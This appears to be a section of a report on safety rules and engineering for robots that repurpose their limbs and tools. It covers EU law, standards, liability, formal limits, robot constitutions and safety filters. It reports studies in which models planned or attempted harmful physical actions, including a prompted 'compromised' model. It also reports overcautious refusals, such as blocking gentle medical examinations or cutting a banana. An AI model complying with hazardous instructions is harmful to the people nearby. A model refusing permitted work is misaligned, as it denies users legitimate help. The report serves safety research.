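The European Union's regulation has special provisions for machinery with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" designed to operate with some autonomy. The maker's risk assessment must include hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale and arise from the intended evolution of that behaviour. The control system must not cause the machine "to perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space". People must be able to correct the machine at all times. Where relevant, the machine must tell its operators what it is going to do and why.

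The rule about task and movement space is the closest the regulation comes to limiting repurposing, but its effect depends on how the maker words the task. A robot whose task is "placing dishes in cupboards by hand" would break the rule by pushing a drawer with its hip. If the task were "household chores", almost nothing the robot did indoors would break it. However, a maker who words the task vaguely has to assess the hazards of everything the task covers.

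The regulation's definitions don't include "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025), in a company blog post, notes that the term has caused considerable debate and argues that it covers more than many technologists assume. It could mean any behaviour that comes from machine learning, or only machines that keep learning after sale. Under the narrower reading, the rule wouldn't apply to a VLA whose weights never change, even though it can produce movements that nobody reviewed.

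Some robots fall between the two. The planner in LITEN, described earlier, stores notes on failed attempts and plans differently the next time, although none of its networks' weights change. The words "behaviour or logic" seem to fit such a system, since its behaviour evolves, so a cautious maker would assume the provisions apply.

### When an outside assessor is required

For most machinery, the maker checks its own design and signs a declaration that the machine meets the requirements. The European Union's regulation requires an outside assessor, called a notified body, for six categories of product, two of which involve machine learning. One is safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. The other is machines with such systems built in, though only the built-in safety system needs outside assessment.

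What matters is therefore whether the learned system itself protects people from some risk:

- A VLA chooses a humanoid's movements, while conventional circuits limit its speed and force. The maker can assess the whole robot itself, even though the VLA is the part that finds new uses.
- A learned vision system slows the robot when it sees a person. If the system counts as self-evolving, a notified body must assess it.
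- The maker relies on the VLA to recognise bleach and leave it alone. The VLA's caution is then arguably a protective measure, which would bring the VLA itself before a notified body.

This gives makers a reason to leave the model's judgment out of their risk assessments. That helps if they install conventional safeguards that work whatever the model does. But where no such safeguard exists, as with the bleach, a maker might not mention the hazard at all.

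The European Commission can add categories to the list. One ground for doing so is uncertainty in the methods for assessing a new technology's risks, and this ground fits general-purpose robots well. The Commission would also have to find a serious inherent risk, taking account of accident records, which so far contain little about repurposed parts.

### The AI Act after July 2026

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. As the law firm Cooley explains, AI that served as a safety component in a machine could have fallen under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. An amending law, published on 24 July 2026, removed most of the overlap. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the German occupational safety body KAN, the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will in future appear only in the Machinery Regulation.

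The Commission still has to write those requirements in a delegated act. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* says they must apply from 2 August 2028. Other products with built-in high-risk AI stay under the AI Act and have the same deadline, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring, have until 2 December 2027.

For about a year and a half from January 2027, makers of AI-controlled machinery will therefore work mainly under the provisions on self-evolving behaviour, until the more detailed AI requirements take effect.

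Even those provisions may not cover some home robots. The European Union's regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot vacuum cleaner probably qualifies as an appliance. It is unclear whether a humanoid that does housework also qualifies, but if it does, the rule about its defined task and movement space will not apply to it.

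### Standards for robots outside factories

A manufacturer that follows an EU-recognised standard can presume that its machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Where the standards have gaps, manufacturers have to work out compliance themselves. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards lag behind the technology.

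ISO 10218 does not apply in homes and public places. The main standard there is ISO 13482, whose current edition, from 2014, covers personal care robots. The new edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, also covers robots in shops, offices and other commercial settings, and includes conditions for physical contact with people. ISO registered the final draft for formal approval in July 2025 but had not published it as of June 2026.

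Humanoids in factories have no dedicated standard yet. According to ISO's proposal for one, ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes machines that balance actively, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial sites. ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to fill this gap. It deals with robots that could become unstable without power, so that cutting the power in an emergency can itself cause a fall.

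The draft of ISO 25785-1 covers intended use and "specified conditions of misuse" that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee. It excludes homes, commercial and industrial floor-cleaning robots, and dangerous loads such as acids. A versatile robot could leave this scope during a shift. The draft covers a humanoid that carries boxes, but if the robot picks up a leaking container of acid, the draft doesn't address the hazards of that load. It is also debatable whether a humanoid with a mop is a floor-cleaning robot.

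China is developing standards specifically for humanoid robots. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes an August draft plan for at least 100 standards by 2028, in areas including capability tests, applications and safety. The first six came out in October, according to the state broadcaster's website (央视网, *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布*, 2026). Anhui News' *Anhui Takes an Active Part in Developing China's First National Standards* (2026) describes them as "recommended" standards, which in China means they are voluntary.

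These six mostly set minimum abilities. *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), a 北京日报 (Beijing Daily) interview with one of the drafters, reports that a humanoid should succeed in at least 90% of attempts to grasp a rigid object with one arm and be able to move loads of 15 kilograms or more. The suggested top speed near people is 0.5 metres per second. That is slow for walking but too fast for some contacts the robot was not designed to make, such as pushing a drawer shut with its hip when someone's fingers are in the way.

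Compulsory rules are at an earlier stage. On 2 December 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed projects to develop nine mandatory standards for humanoid robots in *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (工业和信息化部, 2026). The public had until 9 December to comment on whether to start the projects. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), a Xinhua news agency report, lists mechanical and electrical safety among the subjects covered. A third standard, on ethical design, would require a unique, tamper-proof code for every robot and rules for tracing responsibility.

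| Standard or plan | Covers | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482:2014 | Personal care robots | Published |
| ISO 13482, new edition | Service robots, personal and commercial | Final draft, unpublished (June 2026) |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that balance actively | Committee draft, unpublished (June 2026) |
| ISO 25874 | Requirements common to industrial and service robots | Working draft, unpublished (April 2026) |
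| China's first six humanoid standards | Abilities, system design and simulation tests | Published, in force from 1 April 2027 |
| China's nine mandatory humanoid standards | Mechanical and electrical safety, ethics and others | Proposed projects (December 2026) |
| China's plan for at least 100 humanoid standards | The whole humanoid industry | Draft plan (August 2026) |

No published standard in the table was designed for a household humanoid that finds new uses for its limbs. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 comes closest.

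### Software updates and responsibility

A software update can give an existing robot new uses. Suppose a company buys a humanoid that its maker assessed for carrying boxes in its hands. Two years later, an update lets it lift shutters with one foot while its hands are full. The hardware is the same, but the robot now stands on one leg while it lifts.

Under the European Union's regulation, an update calls for a new assessment if it amounts to a "substantial modification". It has to meet four conditions:

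1. Someone changes the machine, physically or digitally, after it has gone on sale or into use.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
3. The change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
4. Dealing with that risk requires either new guards or protective devices that mean altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

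The shutter update probably meets all four conditions if someone other than the maker installs it and the maker had not planned for it, because lifting with a foot makes a fall more likely and the robot would need extra measures to stay upright. An update that teaches the robot to push boxes with its forearm might create a new hazard but not meet the fourth condition, if a clearer warning in the manual were enough to deal with that hazard. In that case, the update would not need a new assessment under this rule.

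Under the second condition, an update that the original maker planned is not a substantial modification, but the maker should then have included the update's foreseeable hazards in the original risk assessment. The definition does not specify when the maker must have planned the update, so a company could try to argue that any update it releases is planned. It would then have to explain why the original assessment didn't mention lifting with a foot. In any case, a maker that has reason to believe a robot it sold no longer complies must correct, withdraw or recall it.

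Whoever carries out a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for the modified machine, including the assessment. This could be an installer who loads another company's policy onto the robot, or a warehouse that loads it itself. A model supplier that only sells the policy has not obviously modified the machine, but one that sends the policy straight to the robot over the internet arguably has.

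Private owners who modify their own robots for their own use don't take on the manufacturer's duties. If a hobbyist downloads a free policy and their humanoid starts lifting things with its feet, the hobbyist is exempt and the original maker didn't plan the change, so nobody has to reassess the robot unless the policy's supplier counts as having modified it. This gap would matter more if powerful robot policies became freely available.

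A robot that changes itself through learning raises a separate problem, because no person made the change. The regulation addresses this in advance by requiring manufacturers to prevent the machine from altering its own settings or rules, including while it learns, where this could lead to a hazardous situation.

The EU handles compensation for injuries separately from these duties, under its Product Liability Directive. The 2024 revision treats software as a product and covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person can claim from the maker of a defective robot without proving negligence, and also from the supplier of a defective component, which can include an AI model. A court deciding whether a robot was defective has to consider its reasonably foreseeable use and any ability to learn or acquire new features after sale.

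The maker stays liable for defects in updates it controls. Anyone who substantially modifies the robot outside the maker's control can become liable as its manufacturer. An installer or user who was only careless may be liable under national negligence law. In the shutter example, the first claim would usually be against the maker if it released the update, or against the company that loaded the software if that company acted on its own.

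Proving what happened may be harder than working out who is responsible. The European Union's regulation requires makers to provide for a log of safety software versions, which runs for five years after each upload. In self-evolving machines, software-based safety systems must also record data about their decisions and keep it for one year. Both records are only for showing national authorities that the machine complies. They also cover only the safety software, not the policy's choice of a foot over a hand. If a robot hit someone, investigators might be able to confirm from these records that a force limit was working, but not learn why the robot was using its foot.

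## Writing limits that hold whatever the actuator is used for

A force limit on every surface of a robot protects people whatever the robot is doing, but other limits stop working when the robot uses a part in a new way. Whether a limit still works depends on which quantity it restricts and whether the robot can measure that quantity during an unplanned use.

### Five levels

An engineer can write a limit at any of five levels, from the current in a motor to a sentence in ordinary language.

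| Level | Example | What the robot has to sense | A new use it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor current and joint torque | The elbow exerts at most 30 newton metres | Current in each motor | Pushing with the forearm close to the elbow |
| Force and speed at the contact point | No surface presses a hand with more than 140 newtons | Where the contact is, how hard, and with whom | Wiping a plate with a toilet mop |
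| Regions of space | The robot stays out of the fire exit | Its own position and the outline of anything it holds | Pushing boxes into the exit from outside |
| Pairings of tool and object | The brush touches only floors and boxes | What each surface is touching | Pushing a box until it knocks over a glass |
| Plain language | Do not endanger people | What the things in the scene are and mean | A hip push that the written plan leaves out |

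Motor current is the easiest of these quantities to measure, and a cap on it also limits torque, whatever the policy commands. But the force of a steady push is the torque divided by the distance from the joint to the point of contact. With 30 newton metres at the elbow, a robot pushes with 60 newtons at a gripper 50 centimetres away, and with 200 newtons at a point on the forearm 15 centimetres away. If it starts shutting doors with its forearm, it can trap someone's hand with more than 140 newtons while every motor stays within its cap. Lowering the cap to 21 newton metres would prevent this but leave only 42 newtons at the gripper, and the arm needs some of the torque to hold itself up. A torque cap also does little to soften collisions.

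A limit at the contact point most closely matches what injures people, but it needs more sensing. A force sensor in the wrist does not detect a push with the elbow, and a force reading alone does not show whether the robot is pressing on a hand or a cushion.

Limits based on fixed regions of space need much less information, because the robot can check them from its own position and joint angles without recognising anything. As with separation distances, the software has to treat whatever the robot is holding as part of the robot.

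Pairings of surfaces with objects can cover hygiene and chemicals, which have little to do with force. However, the 20 surfaces and 500 household objects in the earlier example make 10,000 possible pairings, and each covers only direct contact.

Plain language can express all of these limits and more, but a model has to interpret it. A model that checks the plan "put the dishes away" won't see that the robot will push something with its hip, because a lower-level policy chooses that movement later. Language rules are therefore better at governing which tool or chemical a robot picks up than which body part it pushes with.

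### Limits on function and limits on effect

A limit on function, such as "the brush only sweeps floors", keeps the robot inside D, the set of functions whose risks somebody has assessed. A limit on effect, such as "no part presses a hand with more than 140 newtons", allows anything in E, the set of effects the robot can produce, except the harmful ones somebody has listed.

The function limit can prevent accidents that nobody foresaw. If the bristles would melt on a hot oven door, the limit keeps the brush away from the oven even if the maker never thought of ovens. But the limit is hard to check, because sweeping up crumbs and pushing a toy can require the same motor commands. It also permits harm within the function, such as spreading solvent across a room while sweeping the floor. And it forbids useful improvisation, such as hooking a jammed piece out of a machine with the brush handle.

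An effect limit doesn't depend on what a brush is for, so it applies equally well to a hip, a mop and a selfie stick. It allows the robot to clear the jam. But it only works if someone has thought of the harm and the robot can sense it, so the 140-newton rule, for example, doesn't prevent harm from the solvent.

A sensible maker would put effect limits on the whole robot and add function limits for the few parts whose effects are severe and hard to sense. Good candidates include blades, heaters and a sprayer full of bathroom cleaner. A function limit on a padded forearm would make the robot much less useful and prevent little harm that a force limit doesn't already prevent.

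### Permitted and forbidden uses

A list of permitted uses blocks any use the maker has not assessed, which a list of forbidden uses would allow. In an invented example, 100 of the 10,000 pairings of surface and object are dangerous, and the maker has time to assess 500 pairings, of which it finds 20 dangerous. Forbidding those 20 would still allow the other 80 dangerous pairings, while permitting only the 480 found safe would block all 100.

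If the maker permits only the 480 pairings it found safe, the robot avoids all 100 dangerous pairings but also refuses 9,420 harmless ones. If the maker instead forbids only the 20 it found dangerous, the robot can use every harmless pairing but can also try the other 80 dangerous ones.

A permitted list is better where a single mistake could be serious and limiting force would not help, as with chemicals or food. Elsewhere, a forbidden list combined with effect limits rules out fewer useful actions. The robot could also ask a person about any pairing on neither list, but an owner who gets 30 questions a day will probably start approving them unread.

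Lists of limits also have to suit the site where the robot works. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots after deployment, argues that a good score on a safety benchmark is not enough to decide what a specific robot may do at a specific site. Moving a box with a foot might be acceptable in an empty warehouse but unacceptable on a hospital ward.

### A contact rule in signal temporal logic

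Limits written in ordinary language can be ambiguous. For example, "never press hard" doesn't specify whether a knock lasting a tenth of a second counts. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for writing limits that a computer can check. Maler and Nickovic introduced it in 2004, according to *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026).

A signal is any quantity that changes over time, such as a robot's position, a joint's speed or its torque. Signal temporal logic (STL) starts from comparisons such as "force is below 140 newtons" and joins them with "and", "or" and "not". It also has three time operators, "always", "eventually" and "until", each of which can have a time window. *Optimizing Demonstrated Robot Manipulation Skills for Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022) gives the example of a robot that must pass through one region between seconds 2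 and 4 and avoid another from second 2 to second 8.

A contact rule that covers every use of every part could be

always ( touch → f < L(s, b) )

The arrow means "if … then". Here f is the contact force, s is the robot or tool surface that touches the person, b is the body region touched, and L is the limit for that surface and region, taken from tables like those for collaborative robots.

STL also provides a measure called robustness, the margin by which a recorded run satisfies or breaks a rule. For a comparison such as f < L, the margin is L − f. *NL2SpaTiaL* (2025) sets out how margins combine: "and" takes the smaller of two margins, and "always" takes the smallest over the whole period. Moments without contact cannot break the contact rule, so they drop out, which leaves

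ρ = the minimum, over all moments of contact, of L(s, b) − f

Suppose the gripper's flat pad presses someone's hand, where the limit is 140 newtons. Successive readings are 60, 120 and 90 newtons, so the margins are 80, 20 and 50. The robustness is the smallest margin, 20 newtons. A peak of 150 newtons would have given a robustness of −10, and a negative value means that the robot broke the rule.

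Suppose that later in the same run the robot picks up a dustpan and presses its edge against the hand, over an area of 0.1 square centimetres. At a pressure limit of 100 newtons per square centimetre, L is 10 newtons. If the edge presses with 15 newtons, the margin is −5, and so is the robustness of the whole run, even though the force was an eighth of the earlier peak.

If the software still treats the pad as the contact surface, it calculates a margin of 125 newtons for the dustpan and reports 20 for the run. The rule holds for new uses only if s is the surface actually in contact. An unfamiliar surface should therefore get the strictest limit until the robot or a person has measured it. This makes the robot weak with new tools at first, which seems a reasonable tradeoff.

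Robustness measures only the worst moment, so one push at 120 newtons gets the same score as 50 such pushes.

The time operators can express harms that no force limit covers. Two examples are:

- always ( the pad touches a toilet → it touches no dishes until someone washes it )
- always ( the robot blocks an exit → the exit is eventually clear, within 10 seconds )

Both hold whether the robot is mopping, pushing or holding a door open. But "touches a toilet" has to come from a camera and a recognition model, and the logic can be no more accurate than they are. (In STL the first rule also needs a time window, and it then obliges someone to wash the pad before the window ends.)

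Researchers already use STL with robots in several ways. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) uses it to state operating constraints for general-purpose robot models. *NL2SpaTiaL* translates instructions in ordinary language into a related logic. This would help a cleaning supervisor who has never written a formula, as long as somebody checks the translation.

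In *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation*, the robustness of a walking rule equals the margin by which the humanoid's centre of mass stays inside a safe region. When a robot cannot satisfy a rule strictly, a planner can use robustness to find the movement that breaks it least. This is useful when the rule is a deadline, but when the rule limits how hard the robot may press on a person, even that movement could injure someone, so stopping is usually better.

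### Robot constitutions

Nobody could write formulas for every danger in a home. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind had AI models write rules in English instead, as they describe in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). A robot constitution is a list of such rules that goes into a model's prompt before each request. The researchers generated theirs in four steps:

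1. A vision-language model takes a real photograph of a home or office and proposes a dangerous change, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw. An image generator makes the change.
2. The vision-language model invents a situation for the robot, with good and bad instructions, and writes a rule against the bad ones. One such rule was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".
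3. A merging program goes through a long list of these rules. It adds a rule to the constitution only if no existing rule covers it and it creates no ethical conflict.
4. A language model invents a case in which a rule gives the wrong result and amends the rule to handle it. It can repeat this many times.

The researchers also amended rules written by people. Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, from a 1942 story, forbids a robot from injuring a human or letting one come to harm through inaction. Taken literally, it could stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, because an incision is an injury. The amended version requires the robot to minimise harm.

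To score the results, the team built a benchmark called ASIMOV. Each item describes a situation, sometimes with an image, and an instruction. In one, a recycling robot with a curious child beside it is told to ignore the child and crush the rubbish. The model judges whether the instruction is undesirable or, if the model has a constitution, whether the instruction violates that constitution. The score is the share of answers that match human judgement, so guessing earns about 50%. Some items come from American hospital injury reports.

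The researchers ran everything twice. In the second run, the prompt told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still obey its constitution, to imitate a model that someone had compromised. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Constitution | Characters | Normal model | Compromised model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
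| "Good Person", 2 lines, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The headline result of 84.3% is an average of the two runs. With a normal model, the very long constitution raised the score by only about four points, and the model without a constitution was at a disadvantage because it had to answer a vaguer question. A two-line constitution did slightly better than the long one. Long lists of rules helped mainly when the model was unreliable.

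Sermanet and colleagues think this is because specific rules leave less to interpretation. A model can apply "Do not exit the fenced area" without any idea of goodness, since the rule is a spatial limit written in words. By the same reasoning, a bad model should follow a concrete rule about repurposing, such as "Never touch food with a tool that has touched the floor", more reliably than "use tools responsibly".

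Rules also fail when a model applies them too literally. In a live test, the model objected to cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. No constitution helps if the model lacks reliable information about the scene. A robot told to deliver a cake might actually be carrying a bomb. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that no perfect constitution exists and that people should review and edit the rules for each site. A factory may want robots to freeze whenever someone is near, but that rule would make them useless in a hospital.

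### From judging instructions to knowing the robot's body

A model can correctly identify knives as dangerous and still be wrong about what its own gripper can hold. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) added questions that test this in a second version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0. The model receives an image and a limit, such as a payload of 10 kilograms per arm, and must point to the objects it may handle. It fails if it points to any object that breaks the limit.

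The limits cover most of the levels described above, including payload and joint torque, the width of the gripper's jaws, the workspace, permitted objects, temperature and hygiene. The models of September 2025 broke them in 38.6% to 75% of cases, and the best models made the most errors on questions about the gripper's type and shape. The three leading models averaged 92.3% at identifying the likely injury from a written description. The models were much better at recognizing danger in general than at applying the limits of a particular body, and repurposing depends heavily on those limits.

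Jindal and colleagues used 200 examples to train a robotics model to list every object in the image, mark whether each satisfied the limit, and only then answer. The trained model broke fewer limits than any of the major models, and its reasoning was half as long.

Scores have since risen sharply. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that Google's newer planning model for robots leads on two safety tests. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, lists Google's figures:

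| Model | Following safety instructions | Human proximity (1 metre) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

The first model in the table came out in April 2026 and the last in July, so models' ability to follow written limits can double in a few months. That ability is still far below what engineers expect of a safety function. If a model makes one proximity judgement an hour, gets 7% wrong, and half of those errors are missed people, it fails about 80,000 times as often as ISO 10218 normally allows for a Class II robot. Google DeepMind's safety page, *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, describes the feature that stopped an earlier model near people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

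Pointing at objects is also easier than acting safely, so a third benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests the planning model while it directs a robot. According to Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, it measures whether the model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person when it is uncertain. A robot would need the last ability when a tool is on neither the permitted nor the forbidden list. Utomo notes that Google's announcement gave no scores for this benchmark.

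### What strict limits cost

A rule that blocks harmful uses of force can block helpful ones too. *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force* (Xie, Rice and Correll, 2025) measured this in two case studies with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 Mini.

In the first, each model saw an image of a person with the robot's directions of movement drawn on it, and had to output the forces and torques for a task. The three helpful tasks were setting a dislocated wrist, making the first cut in stomach surgery and massaging a neck. The three harmful tasks were breaking a wrist, stabbing a man and strangling someone. The researchers made 1,800 requests, and half of the prompts also contained Asimov's First Law and an order to stop if the answer might violate it. A response counted if its force and torque exceeded a set threshold.

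The second study asked for a grip force and counted any force above zero. Its helpful tasks included gently feeling a swollen wrist or neck for fractures.

| Plans the models produced | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Forces and torques, harmful | 53% | 19% |
| Forces and torques, helpful | 50% | 38% |
| Grip force, harmful | 67% | 1.7% |
| Grip force, helpful | 91% | 45% |

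The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. In the grip study, GPT-4.1 Mini kept producing every helpful plan with the safeguard, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet dropped from 73% to none, refusing even the gentle examinations. In the first study, Gemini 2.0 Flash sometimes recognised the harm and planned the movement anyway.

No robot touched anyone in these studies, the models are old, the safeguard was deliberately simple, and a plan counted as helpful whether or not it would have worked. The results still show how a safeguard can look better in a test than in use. If a care robot got 1,000 requests for forceful contact and ten were harmful, then at the rates in the first study the safeguard would block about three harmful plans and 119 helpful ones. Owners who mostly see it block helpful plans will be tempted to turn it off.

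A better-designed check can avoid much of this loss when safe and unsafe steps are easy to separate. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) tested a rule-based planner called RuleGraph, which completed all 40 safe instructions it was given and let no attack through in a separate test of 70 cases. With only 40 safe instructions, the true rate of false refusals could still be as high as about 7%. Those instructions also consisted entirely of safe steps, which made them easier to judge than a request to press on someone's neck. *SayDo* (2026), a test of six models controlling simulated robots, reports how often a model finds a safe alternative as well as how often it acts unsafely. Any test of a limit should report both, because a robot that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score.

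Xie and colleagues' results are mainly evidence against broad prohibitions that a model interprets for itself. Any firm touch might hurt someone, so a cautious model that has to avoid all possible harm will refuse to touch people. A numerical limit on effect would allow the gentle check for fractures and most household chores, but it would stop a crushing grip whatever the robot's reason.

But a numerical force limit cannot allow a robot to set a wrist while preventing it from breaking one, since both may need similar forces in the same place. Such a limit can also prevent the robot from saving a life. Chest compressions for a person in cardiac arrest take roughly 500 newtons, several times the 140 newtons in the worked example.

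A robot that does such work needs a limit with a further input, L(s, b, task), set higher for named tasks that someone has assessed. Only a trained person should be able to switch the exception on, because the package-delivery test showed that a model can badly misjudge when force is justified. A household robot that nobody has assessed for first aid should keep the strict limit, and it can call an ambulance.

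## Enforcing limits while the robot runs

A limit protects people only if some part of the robot applies it to every movement. That part can be the motor itself, the electronics that feed it, a separate stop circuit, or software that corrects the policy's commands. A policy cannot override the parts nearest the motor, but those parts have the least information about what the robot is touching.

### Motors, drives and stops

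The simplest limit is a motor too weak to injure anyone. Class I industrial robots, which cannot press with more than 50 newtons, rely on this. This limit needs no sensor and still holds when the software crashes. But 50 newtons can lift only about 5 kilograms, which is less than a full bucket of water weighs.

A strong motor can be safer if it yields when something pushes back. Gears make this harder. They let a small, fast motor produce a large torque, but they also multiply its inertia (its resistance to changes in speed) by the square of the gear ratio. Suppose a rotor has an inertia of 0.0001 kg·m² and drives the joint through 100:1 gears. Its inertia at the joint is 0.0001 × 100², or 1 kg·m². Half a metre along the arm, this adds 1 / 0.5², or 4 kilograms, to the mass that hits someone. With 10:1 gears it adds only 0.04 kilograms, but the same motor then produces a tenth of the torque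 at the joint. A spring between the motor and the joint also softens a blow, but makes the arm somewhat less precise.

Software can imitate such a spring through impedance control, which lets the arm give way when something pushes it off its path. *Safety-Critical Control for Robotic Manipulators using Collision Cone Control Barrier Functions* (2025) combines this with a filter that avoids collisions. But software can respond only after a sensor registers a change, so at the first instant of a collision the arm still hits with the full mass of its links and gears.

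The motor drive, which supplies the motor's current, can enforce a torque cap. If the policy commands 50 newton metres and the cap is 30, the motor produces 30. In a humanoid's legs, a cap low enough to keep a push with the foot gentle would make the robot collapse. The drive could switch to a lower cap whenever the foot carries no load, but a foot pressing on a door carries a load too, so the higher cap would still apply. If the policy set the cap, the limit would depend on the policy it is meant to constrain.

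A safety-rated stop uses a circuit separate from the main computer, usually with two channels in case one fails. An emergency button, a laser scanner or a speed monitor can trigger it. The circuit may cut the motors' power at once, brake the robot under control and then cut the power, or brake it and keep the motors powered so that it holds its position. But if the robot has already trapped someone's fingers in a drawer, a stop that locks the joints can keep them trapped.

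### Limits below the model

A current cap limits a hip motor in the same way whether the robot is taking a step or shutting a drawer, and whatever the AI model has decided. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, a November 2026 paper from Grid Robotics, argues for placing hard limits below the model for this reason. It divides a robot's software into three layers. A general-purpose model at the top decides what to do, the middle layer contains skills such as VLAs and motion planners, and the bottom layer controls the body, keeps it balanced and enforces its limits without waiting for the model. A separate monitor watches for events such as a person entering the workspace and can trigger a stop under fixed rules. The stop works even if the model fails, so "safety never rests on the model's judgment only".

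Speed is one reason for this arrangement. The bottom layer typically updates 50 to 1,000 times a second. In one test the paper cites, GPT-6 Astra took 18.56 seconds per call when it issued a robot's actions directly. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers about 30 metres in that time. After the model decides to stop the robot, the software must still confirm that the robot has stopped, because a successful "cancel" call shows only that the request went through.

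Models are also poor at refusing hazardous instructions when they control robots. The same paper cites tests in which six models refused 72% of requests in text but only 18% in trials on a real robot. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra obviously hazardous instructions, such as putting a knife in a toy basket. The model controlled a small arm through a loop that repeatedly prompted it for the next motion. It never refused in 15 trials, and it attempted the harmful task in all of them and completed it in four.

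Grid Robotics lets the middle layer enforce some of the hard limits, although that layer can be a learned policy. The monitor may also use a small vision-language model. A limit that must hold whatever a model does therefore belongs in the bottom layer or the hardware.

### Control barrier functions

Torque caps and stops cannot keep a robot a set distance from a person while it keeps working. Training the policy to keep its distance helps, but not enough. *CarryOn* (2026) tested a VLA already fine-tuned on 19,664 safe demonstrations, and the model still broke a safety constraint in 52.6% of episodes. A safety filter instead corrects each command just before the robot carries it out, usually with a control barrier function.

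Let x be the state of the robot and its surroundings. The engineer defines a function h(x) that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it is not. For a minimum distance from a person, it is

h(x) = d − d_min

where d is the current distance. Checking only that h is positive would let the robot race up to the boundary and try to stop there. The filter therefore also limits how quickly h may fall:

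dh/dt ≥ −αh

The constant α sets how fast the robot may approach the limit. If h falls as fast as allowed, then h(t) = h(0)e^(−αt). This shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, so a robot that starts in a safe state stays in one.

Many commands usually satisfy the condition. The filter picks the one closest to the policy's own command, by solving

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

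where u is the command, such as a set of joint speeds. If the policy's command is already safe, the filter leaves it unchanged. Each further limit adds one more condition, and the filter that Morton and Pavone (2025), in *Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions*, describe can handle hundreds at once in real time.

Suppose a person stands still 0.5 metres from the gripper, the minimum distance is 0.3 metres and α is 2 per second. Then h is 0.2 metres, and the gripper may approach at no more than 2 × 0.2, or 0.4 metres per second. If the policy outputs a velocity of 1 metre per second towards the person and 0.5 sideways, the filter cuts the approach speed to 0.4 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. At a distance of 0.4 metres the cap is 0.2 metres per second, and at 0.3 it is zero. If the person walks towards the robot at 0.8 metres per second,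 then at 0.5 metres the gripper has to back away at 0.4 metres per second to keep the distance from shrinking faster than the limit allows.

### A rod the filter does not model

Now the robot picks up a rod that extends 0.15 metres from the gripper towards the standing person. This reduces the gap to 0.35 metres, so h is 0.05 and the correct cap is 0.1 metres per second. A filter that models only the gripper still calculates a cap of 0.4, four times the correct value. If the robot moves as fast as this filter allows, the tip of the rod comes within 0.3 metres of the person after about 0.14 seconds. The filter eventually stops the gripper 0.3 metres from the person, with the tip only 0.15 metres away. A rod longer than 0.3 metres would hit the person while the filter still calculated a safe distance.

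The mathematics is correct in both cases, but the software's model of the robot's shape is wrong, as in the earlier mop example.

Zhen, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *WBAG*, ran π0.5 on 1,600 simulated tabletop episodes with added obstacles. They counted an episode as a violation if any object the robot did not need to touch for the task moved by more than a centimetre. Without a filter, 78.8% of episodes were violations. A filter that covered the whole arm but not the held object reduced this to 22.5%, and adding the held object reduced it to 2.6%. Covering the whole arm was just as important. When the filter modelled the held object but only the end effector of the arm, 31.6% of episodes were violations, because the links further up the arm hit things.

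Before the robot moves, the software builds a three-dimensional model of the object from depth images. Once the gripper has closed on the object, the software attaches the model to the hand and corrects the model's angle as the object settles in the grip.

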